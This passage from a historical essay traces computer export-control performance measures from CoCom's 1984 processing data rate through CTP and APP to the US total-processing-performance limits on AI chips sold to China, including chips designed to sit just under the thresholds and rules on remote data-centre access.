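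Despite the failure of one factory, the CIA thought that further complete factories or detailed production know-how from the West could narrow particular gaps, at least for a time. In an earlier memorandum, it had blamed both the controls, which denied the Soviet Union modern production technology, and the Soviet economic system, which was slow to turn good science into products. It estimated that, even with Western equipment, Soviet industry might not produce a suitable computer for economic data processing until 1975, and that this computer would be a copy of one that American companies had been making since 1964.

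The two explanations also overlap. The CIA listed a lag in computer-aided design among the domestic weaknesses and attributed it partly to the shortage of good computers. CoCom restricted superminis largely because they were useful for designing chips, so the controls may have made this lag worse.

The effect of the performance limits is even harder to isolate, because they applied at the same time as the refusal of exceptions and the embargo on manufacturing know-how. A former Commerce Department official told GAO that the other two policies had amounted to a virtual embargo on microelectronics technology throughout the 1980s. The Soviet lag in microprocessors and memory chips is weak evidence for the effect of speed limits on finished computers, since being allowed to buy faster mainframes would not have taught Soviet factories to make better chips.

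The Soviet Union's own mainframes provide more direct evidence. According to figures the CIA collected, the ES-1065, in production by 1982, took 0.12 microseconds for a fixed-point addition and 0.6 for a multiplication. With the 32-bit instructions of the IBM design it followed, CoCom's formula gives a PDR of 40.8 / 0.192, or about 212 million bits per second, more than four times the 1984 limit. The CIA warned that published Soviet figures were often optimistic, but even at half this speed the ES-1065 would have been well above the limit.

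The limit of 48 million therefore did not determine the fastest mainframe a favoured Soviet institute could use. An imported computer might still have been more reliable and would probably have come with better disks. The CIA believed the Soviet Union had enough computers for important projects that needed only a few, and that other users, including its East European allies, would face shortages and delays. So the speed limit probably affected ordinary factories and offices most, if they could have afforded Western mainframes at all.

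The supermini rule had a clearer effect on what the bloc could make or buy, because in 1984 the Soviet Union had no 32-bit minicomputer of its own. East Germany had to copy a machine it might otherwise have bought, though the rule cannot explain the whole delay because Robotron also started late.

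## How the limits were outgrown and the measure replaced

In January 1985 a small computer was free of control if its processing data rate (PDR) was below 2 million bits per second. By July 1990 the limit was 275 million. A year later CoCom's members replaced the PDR with composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Adjusted peak performance (APP) replaced CTP in 2006 and is measured in weighted teraflops, which are based on trillions of floating-point operations per second.

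The table shows the highest rating, over time, at which an ordinary civilian computer was free of export control for most destinations, including Moscow. From 1993 the figures are American control levels, and a few countries, such as Iran and Syria, faced much lower ones. The personal computers' ratings before 2001 are estimated from their processors' published timings.

| In force | Highest rating free of control | A machine for comparison |
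|---|---|---|
| January 1985 | 2 million bits per second | IBM PC (1981): 5.3 million |
| By 1988 | 6.5 million bits per second | IBM PC AT (1984): about 26 million |
| July 1990 | 275 million bits per second | Fastest 80386 PCs (1989): about 250 million |
| By 1993 | 12.5 MTOPS | 66-megahertz 80486 PC (1992): at least 14.7 MTOPS |
| February 1994 | 260 MTOPS | Powerful workstations (1991): about 200 MTOPS |
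| 1998 | 2,000 MTOPS | Multiprocessor Pentium systems (about 2001): roughly 3,800 MTOPS |
| Until March 2002 | 6,500 MTOPS | One Itanium chip: 6,500 MTOPS |
| March 2002 | 28,000 MTOPS | New desktop computers (2004): 6,000–12,000 MTOPS |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | Four-processor server (2006): 0.006 weighted teraflops |

### The small-computer exemption by 1988

The first two rows are comparable in purpose because both describe small civilian computers outside the embargo. Hong Kong's 1988 *Import and Export (Strategic Commodities) Regulations* attach many more conditions than the newspapers reported in 1985. The manufacturer had to ship the computer as a complete system and had to have announced it for an identifiable civil use. The central processor could contain no more than two microprocessors, and none could work on more than 16 bits at a time. The exemption allowed one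 hard disk of up to 25 megabytes. Some of these conditions may date from 1984, so the exemption may have loosened by more than the two speed limits suggest, and it is unlikely to have loosened by less.

The memory limit rose from 1.15 million to 6.2 million bits, or about 757 kilobytes. This was probably no coincidence, since programs on an IBM PC could normally use 640 kilobytes, a little less than the new limit. IBM's PC XT, still under control in January 1985, now fell within the limits on speed, memory and disk size.

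The new exemption covered IBM's personal computers of 1981 and 1983, but offices were already buying faster models. The PC AT, which IBM put on sale in August 1984, a month after the CoCom agreement, did not qualify. Its 80286 processor took 7 cycles to add a number from memory and 24 to multiply by such a number, which gives an average of 9.55 cycles in CoCom's formula. At 6 million cycles per second, the rating is 40.8 bits in 1.59 microseconds, or about 26 million bits per second.

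The limit for embedded computers, which is comparable in the same way, rose more slowly, from 28 million to 43 million.

### A quarter of the list each year

The United States had sought more frequent updates than the old list reviews allowed. Channon told Parliament that a high-level meeting on 6 and 7 February 1985 had approved a new procedure, which divided the lists into four segments (Hansard, 1985).

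The glossary of the 1987 National Academies report calls this "continuous review". CoCom examined a fourth of the entries each year and published the changes annually. At that pace, each entry came up for routine review every four years, no faster than before. The new system was better mainly because a member could ask for a review of a particular entry in any year, and an agreement on one subject no longer had to wait for the whole list. Any one government could still block a change.

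### The finding that freed the PC AT

American companies found a way around the deadlock through US law. The Commerce Department could issue a finding of foreign availability and remove the control on a product if the Soviet bloc could get a comparable one from outside the control system.

In August 1987, Lachica reported in *U.S. Mulls Easing 16-Bit Computer Export Controls* that the department had begun to survey the world supply of foreign-made 16-bit personal computers at the manufacturers' request. A Pentagon official told him there was a consensus that the technology had matured and might no longer need licensing. That consensus did not last, and the Defense Department argued repeatedly against lifting the restrictions during an 18-month review (Los Angeles Times, 1989).

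Commerce Secretary Robert Mosbacher announced the release on 18 July 1989. The Christian Science Monitor's *US Eases Curbs on Computer Exports to East Bloc* (1989) names the Apple Macintosh Plus, IBM's PS/2 and machines compatible with the PC AT. The next day the defence secretary, Richard Cheney, told reporters he disagreed with the decision. It had not needed the Pentagon's approval, as a change of policy would have, because it was a finding of fact. Officials said Commerce had not had to notify the President in advance either. A White House spokesman said President Bush supported Mosbacher.

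The order that took effect on 15 August also went against the Pentagon on laptops. Commerce had left them out of its study at the Pentagon's insistence, according to *PC Glasnost* (Kelley, 1989). *U.S. Adds Laptop Computers to Listing Of Products That Can Be Sold* reported that the final order included them, along with more powerful PS/2 models. Kelley also reported that CoCom lifted its own restrictions from the same date.

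Mosbacher argued that the release would help one of the country's most competitive export industries. Physics Today (1989) reports that he also argued controls would be stronger without restrictions that scientists and businessmen thought futile.

The AT had been on sale for five years by then. The National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991) examined the case and called the procedure for such findings seriously flawed. Terms such as "sufficient quantity" had no satisfactory definition, so each department could interpret them to suit its own concerns. The subpanel wanted officials to look for products that were about to become widely available, instead of waiting for evidence that proscribed countries were using them.

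### The releases of 1990 and 1991

In 1990 CoCom's members changed the limits much faster, because the communist governments of Eastern Europe had fallen. The White House proposed lifting export controls to all destinations on computers rated up to 275 million bits per second. This was half the "China Green Line" of 550 million, the level up to which China already received favourable treatment.

The members accepted a limit of 275 million bits per second at a meeting in June. Tech Monitor reported that most personal computers up to the 80386 level, with up to 32 megabytes of memory, would be almost free of restrictions from 1 July. The limit was slightly above the rating of the fastest 80386 then on sale, which ran at 33 million cycles per second. With 48-bit instructions, CoCom's formula gives that processor about 250 million bits per second. The first 80486 machines, which had appeared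 in 1989, already exceeded the limit.

The release also covered minicomputers such as Digital's MicroVAX 3000. The 1984 agreement would have classed such a machine as a supermini and banned its export.

The 48 million limit of 1984 marked the top of the band where CoCom presumed approval, so it is not directly comparable with the limit of 275 million. Its nearest equivalents in 1990 were higher. Companies could apply for licences for systems rated up to 1,000 million, which included 80486 personal computers and IBM's 3090E mainframes. Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia, which had promised to prevent re-exports, were to receive favourable consideration for systems rated up to 2,000 million.

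The limit rose from 6.5 million to 275 million in about two years. Faster chips alone cannot explain this rise, because they had made the old limit absurdly low well before 1988. The main change in 1990 was in how the members viewed the buyers.

In May 1991 the members agreed on a shorter "core list", which halved the number of controlled items and ended the 1984 rules for personal computers after less than seven years. Tech Monitor reported that 32-bit microcomputers and Control Data's Cyber 960 would need no licence from September, while supercomputers would remain under close control.

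### A proposal to run tests

By then officials had spent several years looking for a better measure. As Lawrence showed, computers with many processors had made the PDR unreliable. The formula ranked machines in the wrong order, and raising the limits could not fix that.

In April 1988 the Commerce Department's committee of six specialists met to choose test programs that might replace the PDR's floating-point formula. Its members included Jack Dongarra of Argonne National Laboratory and David Bailey of NASA. Bailey and colleagues recommended four tests:

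- **Linear equations.** The computer solves 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns. The manufacturer may use any algorithm and tune the program by hand.
- **Vector arithmetic.** The computer adds and multiplies lists of roughly 10 to 1,000 numbers, because some machines are fast only on long lists.
- **Scalar arithmetic.** The computer runs five short programs that handle numbers one at a time. Such work could take up 30 per cent of supercomputing at Los Alamos.
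- **Logical operations.** The computer combines lists of bits, work that the PDR ignored altogether.

The committee deliberately scored computers on their best-case performance. It treated export control as a game in which one side tries to minimise the other's greatest possible gain, so it assumed that a foreign buyer had chosen the computer because it suited a particular problem and would program it ideally.

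The linear equations test ran on the whole computer. For the other tests, an official would multiply one processor's score by the number of processors. On these tests, a machine with sixteen processors would score sixteen times as much as one processor, however slowly its processors exchanged data. The official would average only the best three of the five scalar results and the better half of the vector results.

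Two of the six members were uncomfortable with the multiplication. They thought the best case for the buyer might be too rare to be a realistic guide, and suggested running a copy of each test on all the processors at once, which would have revealed any time the processors lost competing for memory. The majority replied that some real problems did divide almost perfectly among processors. This is the stronger argument for export control, because one such problem is enough to make the computer useful to a weapons laboratory.

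### Why CoCom kept a calculated figure

CoCom's members instead adopted CTP, which officials could again calculate from a manual. The best evidence for their reasons dates from the end of CTP's use, in *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports. The guide lists four requirements for a rating system, which had to be easy to complete, independent of software, open to government audit and able to produce a single number. It attributes the same requirements to its predecessor of November 1991, which accompanied the introduction of CTP.

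The four tests met these requirements poorly. They could only be run on a working computer, and a separate limit for each test would have given governments more figures to agree on. The results also depended on software. According to the guide, a good compiler and careful tuning could double the speed of some programs.

Gordon Bell attacked the new measure, CTP, in *If you like pointless exercises* in May 1991, while it was still a proposal. He was chief scientist at Stardent, which made high-performance computers, so he had a commercial interest in the rules. He thought the PDR was acceptable if officials insisted on one number, because it was close to the peak speed that manufacturers advertised and a test could confirm it. He wrote that no machine could ever deliver its CTP, because CTP had no physical meaning. He wanted the government to set thresholds using one or two tests that the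 industry already used, and to let the thresholds change over time.

Bell was right that nobody could measure CTP, but export officials mainly needed an upper bound on a machine's performance and a way to rank machines by performance.

### How CTP worked

The method has three steps, which the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) sets out in full. An official first found the rate R at which each computing element (typically an arithmetic unit) could work. With the execution time t in microseconds, the rates were:

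R = 1 / t for floating-point addition or multiplication, whichever was faster

R = 1 / (3t) for fixed-point addition

A floating-point operation therefore counted three times as much as a fixed-point addition that took the same time. The official then adjusted the rate for the word length WL, the number of bits in the operand, to get the theoretical performance TP:

TP = R × (1/3 + WL / 96)

The factor was 1 for 64-bit numbers, two-thirds for 32-bit numbers and one-half for 16-bit numbers. The official tried every operand length the machine supported and kept the highest result.

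A 66 MHz 80486 could complete one 32-bit addition per cycle. Its fixed-point rate was 66 / 3 = 22, and its theoretical performance on such additions was 22 × 2/3 = 14.7 MTOPS. This common office chip therefore exceeded the American control level, which was still 12.5 MTOPS when Commerce reviewed it in 1993.

In the last step, the official added up the elements that could work at the same time. The fastest counted in full and each of the others counted at a discount:

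CTP = TP₁ + C₂TP₂ + … + CₙTPₙ

For processors with separate memories, the discount depended on their place in the order from fastest to slowest:

| Place in the order | Coefficient C with fast connections |
|---|---:|
| 2 to 32 | 0.75 |
| 33 to 64 | 0.60 |
| 65 to 256 | 0.45 |
| Above 256 | 0.30 |

If the connections to a processor carried less than 20 million bytes per second, the official generally reduced that processor's coefficient in proportion. Sixteen equal processors with fast connections counted as 12.25 processors (1 + 15 × 0.75), and 1,024 counted as about 360. CTP closed the gap in the PDR rules that had let a sixteen-processor machine qualify for export to China while a weaker two-processor machine did not.

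CTP also dealt with several of the PDR's other faults. It gave credit for long numbers and pipelining, and it rated processors that did only logical operations. Bell objected that fast logical operations on 16-bit data could earn the same rating as 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. Under the 1994 text this was possible, but a processor that did only simple logic would have needed to perform six 16-bit operations for every 64-bit floating-point operation.

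The rules did not add together the performance of computers connected by a local or wide area network. This was reasonable in 1991, when such networks were slow, but the exclusion later became the measure's largest gap.

### MTOPS limits from 1992 to 2002

In 1992, the Commerce Department defined a supercomputer as a machine rated at 195 MTOPS or more (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*). Bell had already pointed out that powerful workstations were near 200 MTOPS.

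In 1993 the Commerce Department moved to raise its ordinary threshold from 12.5 to 67 MTOPS, based on another foreign availability finding. Tech Monitor reported that the United States would try to persuade its CoCom allies, and would have to act alone after four months if they did not agree. Computer companies wanted a much higher threshold. Their chief executives lobbied Washington for six weeks that summer, according to *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers*. Companies were about to ship tens of thousands of advanced computers, and their lobbyists warned that the department would be overwhelmed by licence applications.

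In February 1994, five weeks before CoCom closed, the Bureau of Export Administration raised the supercomputer threshold from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS. The United States had wanted 2,000, but it needed the agreement of Japan, the other main manufacturer, which would not go above 1,500. The same notice removed controls on computers up to 260 MTOPS for most destinations, following a change to CoCom's list.

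CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began in July 1996 with 33 members. The members agree on common lists, but none can veto another's sale. The United States had already sorted destinations for computers into tiers that January. Russia, China, India and Pakistan were in the third tier, where computers above 2,000 MTOPS needed a licence for military use and those above 7,000 MTOPS needed one for any use.

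Congress made the limits harder to change. A law for fiscal year 1998 required exporters to give notice before shipping a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. The President could raise that level, but only six months after justifying the change to Congress. In July 1999 the Clinton administration proposed 6,500 MTOPS, and the White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (1999) cited the millions of servers and workstations sold worldwide each year. The new level took effect on 1 February 2000, the same day the administration announced that it needed to raise the level again, to 12,500. That increase took effect on 14 August, and 16 days later the administration told Congress of further changes.

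International agreement was no quicker. The Wassenaar members decided in December 2000 to raise the control level for computers. The United States raised its level from 6,500 to 28,000 MTOPS in March 2002, fifteen months later (Federal Register, 2002). At about the same time, it let companies ship computers of up to 190,000 MTOPS to third-tier countries without an individual licence. A popular kind of server with 32 Itanium processors was reportedly rated at exactly 190,000 MTOPS.

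McLoughlin and Fergusson report that GAO found the administration was basing such decisions on what was available and had not worked out which military uses it needed to prevent. In 2000 and 2001 GAO, the Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, all recommended abandoning MTOPS. The institute thought that no other single measure would be adequate either. President Clinton said in January 2001 that he favoured ending the computer controls but could not, because the 1998 law required them.

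### Adjusted peak performance

The United States and Japan proposed a replacement in 2005, and the Wassenaar members accepted it unanimously that December. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) put it into American law on 24 April 2006 and explained what had gone wrong with CTP.

Manufacturers had added circuits for sound and video to cheap processors, and these circuits performed many operations at once on short numbers. CTP counted those operations, which overstated the machines' scientific power by up to a factor of two. CTP also underrated vector supercomputers compared with large collections of ordinary processors, although the vector machines mattered more for national security. The calculation had become so complicated that it sometimes required a manufacturer's confidential data, and experts still disagreed about the result.

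Officials had considered simply counting processors, or including the speed of memory and connections in the measure. They rejected these ideas because they raised new problems of definition or required even more confidential data.

The formula they chose is much simpler than CTP. For each processor, an official multiplies the clock speed by the number of 64-bit floating-point additions and multiplications per cycle, then multiplies the result by 0.9 for a vector processor or 0.3 for any other. The official then adds up the results for all the processors. The weights came partly from the results of a later version of Dongarra's linear-equation test, but nobody had to run a test on the computer under review.

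The limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops allowed ordinary processors a combined peak of 2.5 teraflops and vector processors only 0.83. The guide's examples show how much depended on the connections:

| System | Processors | Rating (weighted teraflops) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cluster of four-processor servers on Ethernet | Any number | 0.006 |
| Cray XT3, with ordinary processors | 1,024 | 1.60 |
| Cray X1E, with vector processors | 16 | 0.26 |
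| Cray X1E, with vector processors | 1,024 | 16.6 |

The processors in the cluster and the XT3 had the same clock speed and did the same number of operations per cycle. Cray's special network made the XT3 count as one computer, whereas a cluster on a standard network had the rating of its fastest server. A buyer could therefore assemble 256 such servers, with as many processors as the XT3, and stay at less than one per cent of the limit.

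The regulators knew this, and set the limit partly because China had clusters of ordinary machines, several of which were on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers. They set the limit for computer software and technology at 0.04 weighted teraflops, just above the rating they expected from a processor due by the end of 2007.

### Chips, designs and outside sellers

Faster chips made particular limits obsolete but did not necessarily make the measure itself unusable. Between February 1994 and March 2002, the American control level rose from 260 to 28,000 MTOPS, doubling about every 14 months. The National Academies subpanel had suggested two ways to automate such increases. One was to control only a fixed percentage of the most powerful computers. The other was a "sunset" rule that would end controls on a product after a period based on its price, unless an agency successfully objected.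 For a product costing $4,000 or less, controls would end after two years. The basic PC AT cost just under $4,000 in 1984, so this rule could have ended controls on it in 1986 instead of 1989.

A limit that rose as commercial computers got faster would not necessarily have reflected the danger of exporting them. McLoughlin and Fergusson cite the often-repeated example that engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray rated at 958 MTOPS. That was below the 1994 supercomputer threshold, and the machine remained just as useful for designing aircraft after desktop computers overtook it.

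New designs also caused failures that raising the limit could not fix. The PDR could not rate machines built from many processors with separate memories, and CTP overrated chips with video circuits. Neither CTP nor APP combined the performance of computers clustered on an ordinary network. *High-Performance Computing*, by Goodman, Levin and colleagues, describes how IBM advertised that a cluster of its workstations had replaced a Cray supercomputer at the Livermore weapons laboratory. It also warns against judging such systems by their hardware alone. Intel spent hundreds of person-years on software for its parallel computers, which were almost useless without it. Controls on specialised software could therefore still slow a buyer who already had the processors.

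Sellers outside the system could defeat even an accurate measure and an up-to-date limit. One example was the transputer, a British microprocessor designed to link easily with others of its kind. Its makers had produced more than a million, and the main distributor had offices in India and around the Pacific. Goodman and colleagues noted that a buyer could connect several hundred into one fast computer, and that an Indian centre already sold such a machine. Hundreds of ordinary microprocessors could fit in a suitcase.

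The Chinese clusters combined all three problems, but American policy had contributed too. In January 2003 the United States lifted export controls on general-purpose microprocessors for civilian buyers in almost every country, to match a Wassenaar decision from 2002. After that, a limit on complete computers was unlikely to stop those buyers from connecting the chips themselves. American companies exported $780 million of computers and components to China in 2004, while licence applications for computer equipment, software and technology for China came to about $35 million in that fiscal year.

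## Performance thresholds for AI chips compared with the 1984 limits

In October 2022, the United States again limited the performance of single chips, nearly twenty years after lifting controls on most microprocessors for civilian buyers. The new limits applied to the processors that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI), and the main target was China. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* described the limits as a landmark in relations between the two countries. The paper came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), which had earlier recommended abandoning MTOPS.

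The Bureau of Industry and Security has revised the rules repeatedly since then:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and connections of at least 600 gigabytes per second |
| October 2023 | Connection speed dropped as a test; limits on performance density added |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside AI chips |
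| January 2025 | The "AI diffusion rule", a worldwide licensing system that the government never enforced |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of some sales to China that officials had previously expected to refuse |
| November 2026 | Licences for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies; five more countries; formal end of the diffusion rule |

### TPP and the processing data rate

TPP is a speed multiplied by a number of bits, as the processing data rate (PDR) was. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, give the formula:

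TPP = 2 × M × b

M is the number of multiply–accumulate operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, and b is the number of bits in each operand. A multiply–accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so it counts as two operations. Running an AI model consists largely of these operations. NVIDIA's A100, released in 2020, can perform 156 trillion of them per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992.

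An exporter calculates the figure for every length of number the chip supports and uses the highest. Some chips can skip zeros in suitably arranged data, which doubles their advertised speed, but the rules count only the ordinary speed. NVIDIA's published figures give these ratings:

| Chip | Operations per second (trillions) | Bits | TPP | Chips needed to match one B300 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
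| A100 | 312 | 16 | 4,992 | 11.2 |
| H100 | 989 | 16 | 15,824 | 3.54 |
| H20 | 148 | 16 | 2,368 | 23.6 |
| B300 | 14,000 | 4 | 56,000 | 1 |

The B300, NVIDIA's leading chip of 2025, gets its highest rating from arithmetic on very short numbers. Its rating on 16-bit numbers would be about 36,000. Adjusted peak performance would have been a poor measure of such chips because it counts only 64-bit arithmetic. AMD's MI355X, also from 2025, is 63 times as fast as the B300 on 64-bit numbers, but the two are close in speed on 16-bit numbers.

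Unlike PDR, TPP leaves out the length of instructions. It uses whichever operand length gives the highest rating, as Lawrence suggested for PDR in 1989. TPP is based on the assumption that the buyer wants to multiply and add, which is realistic for AI.

Arguments about which bits to count continued after the measure changed. *Back to Bits* (Hawkins and Vuduc, 2025) reports that the rule first counted the bits in a calculation's inputs or outputs, whichever were longer, and that the bureau soon changed this to the inputs alone. A chip that multiplied 8-bit numbers and stored the results in 32 bits could have received a rating four times higher under the first version than under the second. A similar problem had arisen in the Pentagon's draft handbook with processors that converted 16-bit numbers to 32 bits internally.

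Hawkins and Vuduc think the government has kept adding corrections because its measures lack a theoretical basis. They propose measuring how much information passes from a computation's inputs to its outputs. Two 8-bit integers contain at most 16 bits of information, and multiplying and adding them also counts as 16 bits under TPP (2 × 8). By this standard, TPP is a reasonable approximation, even though officials arrived at it by trial and error.

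### Chips designed to the limit

The A100 exceeded the 2022 performance limit by four per cent, and its connections to other chips ran at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the limit for connection speed. The bureau had evidently based both limits on the A100. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both, so NVIDIA made the A800, with the same processing speed but connections of 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 was a similar version of the H100, and NVIDIA could legally sell it in China even though the H800's total processing performance (TPP) was more than three times the limit.

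CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* criticises the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for relying on connection speed as a bottleneck. Manufacturers could understate the speed or sell chips with "configurable" connections that a buyer could adjust later. BIS's October 2023 revision, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, therefore dropped this test (Access Partnership, *Biden Administration expands semiconductor export restrictions*) and barred the A800 and H800 as well.

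The new test was performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without it, a manufacturer could have sold smaller chips of the same advanced design, each below 4,800, for the buyer to connect. Del Sozzo and colleagues set out the limits as they stood in 2025, in two classes:

- **Upper class:** a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92.
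- **Lower class:** a TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 to 5.92.

NVIDIA produced three more chips, mainly for export, that fell just outside both classes. Its published speeds and chip sizes give these ratings:

| Chip | TPP | Density | Limit it narrowly avoided |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.91 | TPP of 2,400 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.14 | Density of 3.2 |
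| L2 | 1,544 | 5.24 | TPP of 1,600 |

Each chip was within four per cent of a limit. The performance density limit did at least make it expensive to design chips so close to the limits, because the H20 used as much silicon as an H100 but had only 15 per cent of the H100's total processing performance (TPP).

For some work, however, the H20 was much better than one would expect from that percentage. The speed of running a finished AI model often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory than on how fast it does arithmetic. The H20 could read 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with 3,350 for the standard H100. CoCom's 1984 rules were less exposed to this problem because they limited memory as well as speed, although they limited the memory's size rather than how fast it could be read. In April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence for the H20 after all, but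 it relented that summer.

Computer manufacturers had less reason to design around CoCom's limits than NVIDIA had to design around the limits on AI chips. The Soviet bloc bought too few American computers to justify a special model, while China was a large market for NVIDIA. Telephone exchanges are a closer parallel to AI chips, since Alcatel offered the Soviet Union a version of System 12 without the signalling system that CoCom controlled. A chip designer can respond faster than Alcatel could, by disabling parts of an existing product.

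### The licensing bands for China

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that NVIDIA could sell its H200 to China, and AMD its MI325X, in return for a 25 per cent fee to the US government, JD Supra reports. The H200 has the same processing speed as the H100 but more and faster memory. The policy took effect on 15 January 2026 through Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The November rule apparently left it in place, since the bureau's summary of that rule lists no change to it. In December 2026 exports from the United States to users in China therefore fell into three bands:

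| Chip | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Outside both performance classes | No licence under these limits |
| In either class, with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second | Case-by-case review, if the exporter meets the conditions |
| In either class, but at or above 21,000 or 6,500 | Presumption of denial |

The bureau set the TPP limit of 21,000 to fit a chip already on sale, AMD's MI325X. AMD's published speed gives the chip a TPP of about 20,900, less than one per cent below the limit. CoCom had done much the same in 1990 with the fastest 80386 personal computers. NVIDIA's H20 differed in that the company had designed it to fit an existing limit.

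Under the 1984 rules even fairly fast mainframes had a presumption of approval, whereas under the AI rules chips with a high rating face a presumption of denial. Even below the upper limit, an exporter must meet several conditions to get an individual review. It must show that American customers won't have to wait for their orders and that the recipient will screen its own users. Sales to military users remain forbidden, as they were in every CoCom band.

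Two of the conditions have no counterpart in the 1984 bands. One requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test a sample of each shipment. This partly revives Bailey and colleagues' proposal that laboratories check computers' performance, but here the laboratory confirms the exporter's figures, and the limit still applies to theoretical speed.

The other condition is that a company may ship to China no more than half as many units of a product as it has shipped to users in the United States. If NVIDIA had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send 500,000 to China, with the combined TPP of about 141,000 B300s. CoCom's speed bands did not limit the number of machines, although the Pentagon had worried more about tens of thousands of small computers than about a few. The chip cap addresses that worry, but it rises with American purchases, so it does not set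 a fixed limit on China's computing power.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* objects that the policy gives China more high-end chips than it would otherwise have, which helps it develop better models. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the change cut the gap between the best chip available in the United States and the best NVIDIA could export to China from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. A foreign buyer could get twice as much performance as before for the same money.

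### Many chips used together

A limit on each chip does little to restrict a buyer who can combine thousands of them. PDR had the same weakness with machines built from many processors. CSIS thinks the 2022 rule did not adequately account for what developers could do with large numbers of weaker chips, even if combining them was very inefficient.

About 6,700 H20s match 1,000 H100s by TPP alone. The H20s need far more silicon and space, and the software has to divide the work among more chips. But the bureau dropped its test for connection speed in 2023, so NVIDIA could give the H20 the same fast connections as the H100, which made H20s easier to use in large numbers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the controls themselves provide no way to stop a buyer from combining weaker chips.

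A company could rent controlled chips without importing them. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore train a model in a foreign data centre on chips it could not have bought. The Institute for Security and Technology called this the path of least resistance.

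The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, requires a licence when an exporter knows that controlled chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. Data centres that already provided computing power to these companies had 90 days to obtain a licence.

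The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. About 760 H200s or 215 B300s would exceed it. The rule counts linked data centres together if they share resources and balance workloads as a single system.

The combined TPP counts processors in separate machines in full, however slowly they exchange data, as the cumulative total processing data rate did in the 1980s. This overstates the usable performance of poorly connected machines, but a rule that makes no allowance for slow connections is harder to evade by redesigning the network.

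A customer might avoid the threshold by renting just under 12 million from each of several unrelated operators. Ansari raises the same problem with identity checks, since a customer refused by one provider can spread its work over others. The limit also covers access to data centres, not the total computing power that a company inside China can assemble from chips it already has.

### How quickly chips passed the limits

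The A100, released two years before the US government set its AI chip limit, already exceeded that limit. The government deliberately set it that low to keep the chips available to China behind the leading ones. The 1984 limits for small computers were meant to separate ordinary goods from strategic ones, so they failed once ordinary computers became fast enough to exceed them. A fixed AI chip limit becomes more restrictive as the best chips improve, which is part of its purpose.

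NVIDIA's chips have roughly doubled their speed on 16-bit numbers every 1.43 years, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. They judge that the 2025 rules limited exportable chips to a performance level that leading chips had surpassed in 2020. Allowing exports of the H200 raised the limit to a level surpassed in 2024.

Export controls have again begun to cover mass-market hardware, this time for gaming. NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 4090, a graphics card sold to consumers from 2022, has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 5,285, so the 2023 rules covered it. NVIDIA made a slower version for China, with a TPP of about 4,708. Customers with no strategic purpose buy such cards in large numbers, as they did personal computers in the 1980s.

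The United States has kept the licence threshold of 4,800 since 2022 but has changed its policy on approving licences. The new limit of 21,000 is 4.4 times as high and came 39 months later, equivalent to doubling every 18 months, which is close to the rate at which chip performance has grown. The match may be accidental, since the first limit determines which chips need a licence and the second is used in deciding whether to approve one. But Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the change by saying that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology".

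A TPP of 4,800 corresponds to 4,800 trillion bits per second, 100 million times CoCom's main 1984 limit of 48 million. That growth is equivalent to doubling about every 17 months for 38 years. The comparison is rough because PDR, CoCom's measure, included instructions and applied to a whole computer rather than a chip.

### One government instead of fifteen

CoCom's members bargained over the 1984 limits for most of two years, whereas the United States wrote the AI chip limits by itself and revised them after a year. It didn't have to persuade another government before closing the A800 loophole, and it could easily reverse its own decisions, as it did on the H20 and the diffusion rule.

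The allies have had some influence without a vote. Morrison Foerster reports that industry and America's partners protested against the diffusion rule, and that in May 2025 the bureau announced it would not enforce it. Exporters then waited until November 2026 for the formal withdrawal. In CoCom, the allies' objections could have blocked the rule before publication.

The United States extends its limits to foreign sellers through its foreign direct product rule, under which it claims authority over some goods made abroad with American technology. Morrison Foerster notes that the version for AI chips still applies worldwide. Reagan claimed similar control over foreign companies' sales in his pipeline sanctions, and the allies strongly resisted. The claim is easier to enforce for AI chips because chip manufacturers depend heavily on American designs, software and equipment.

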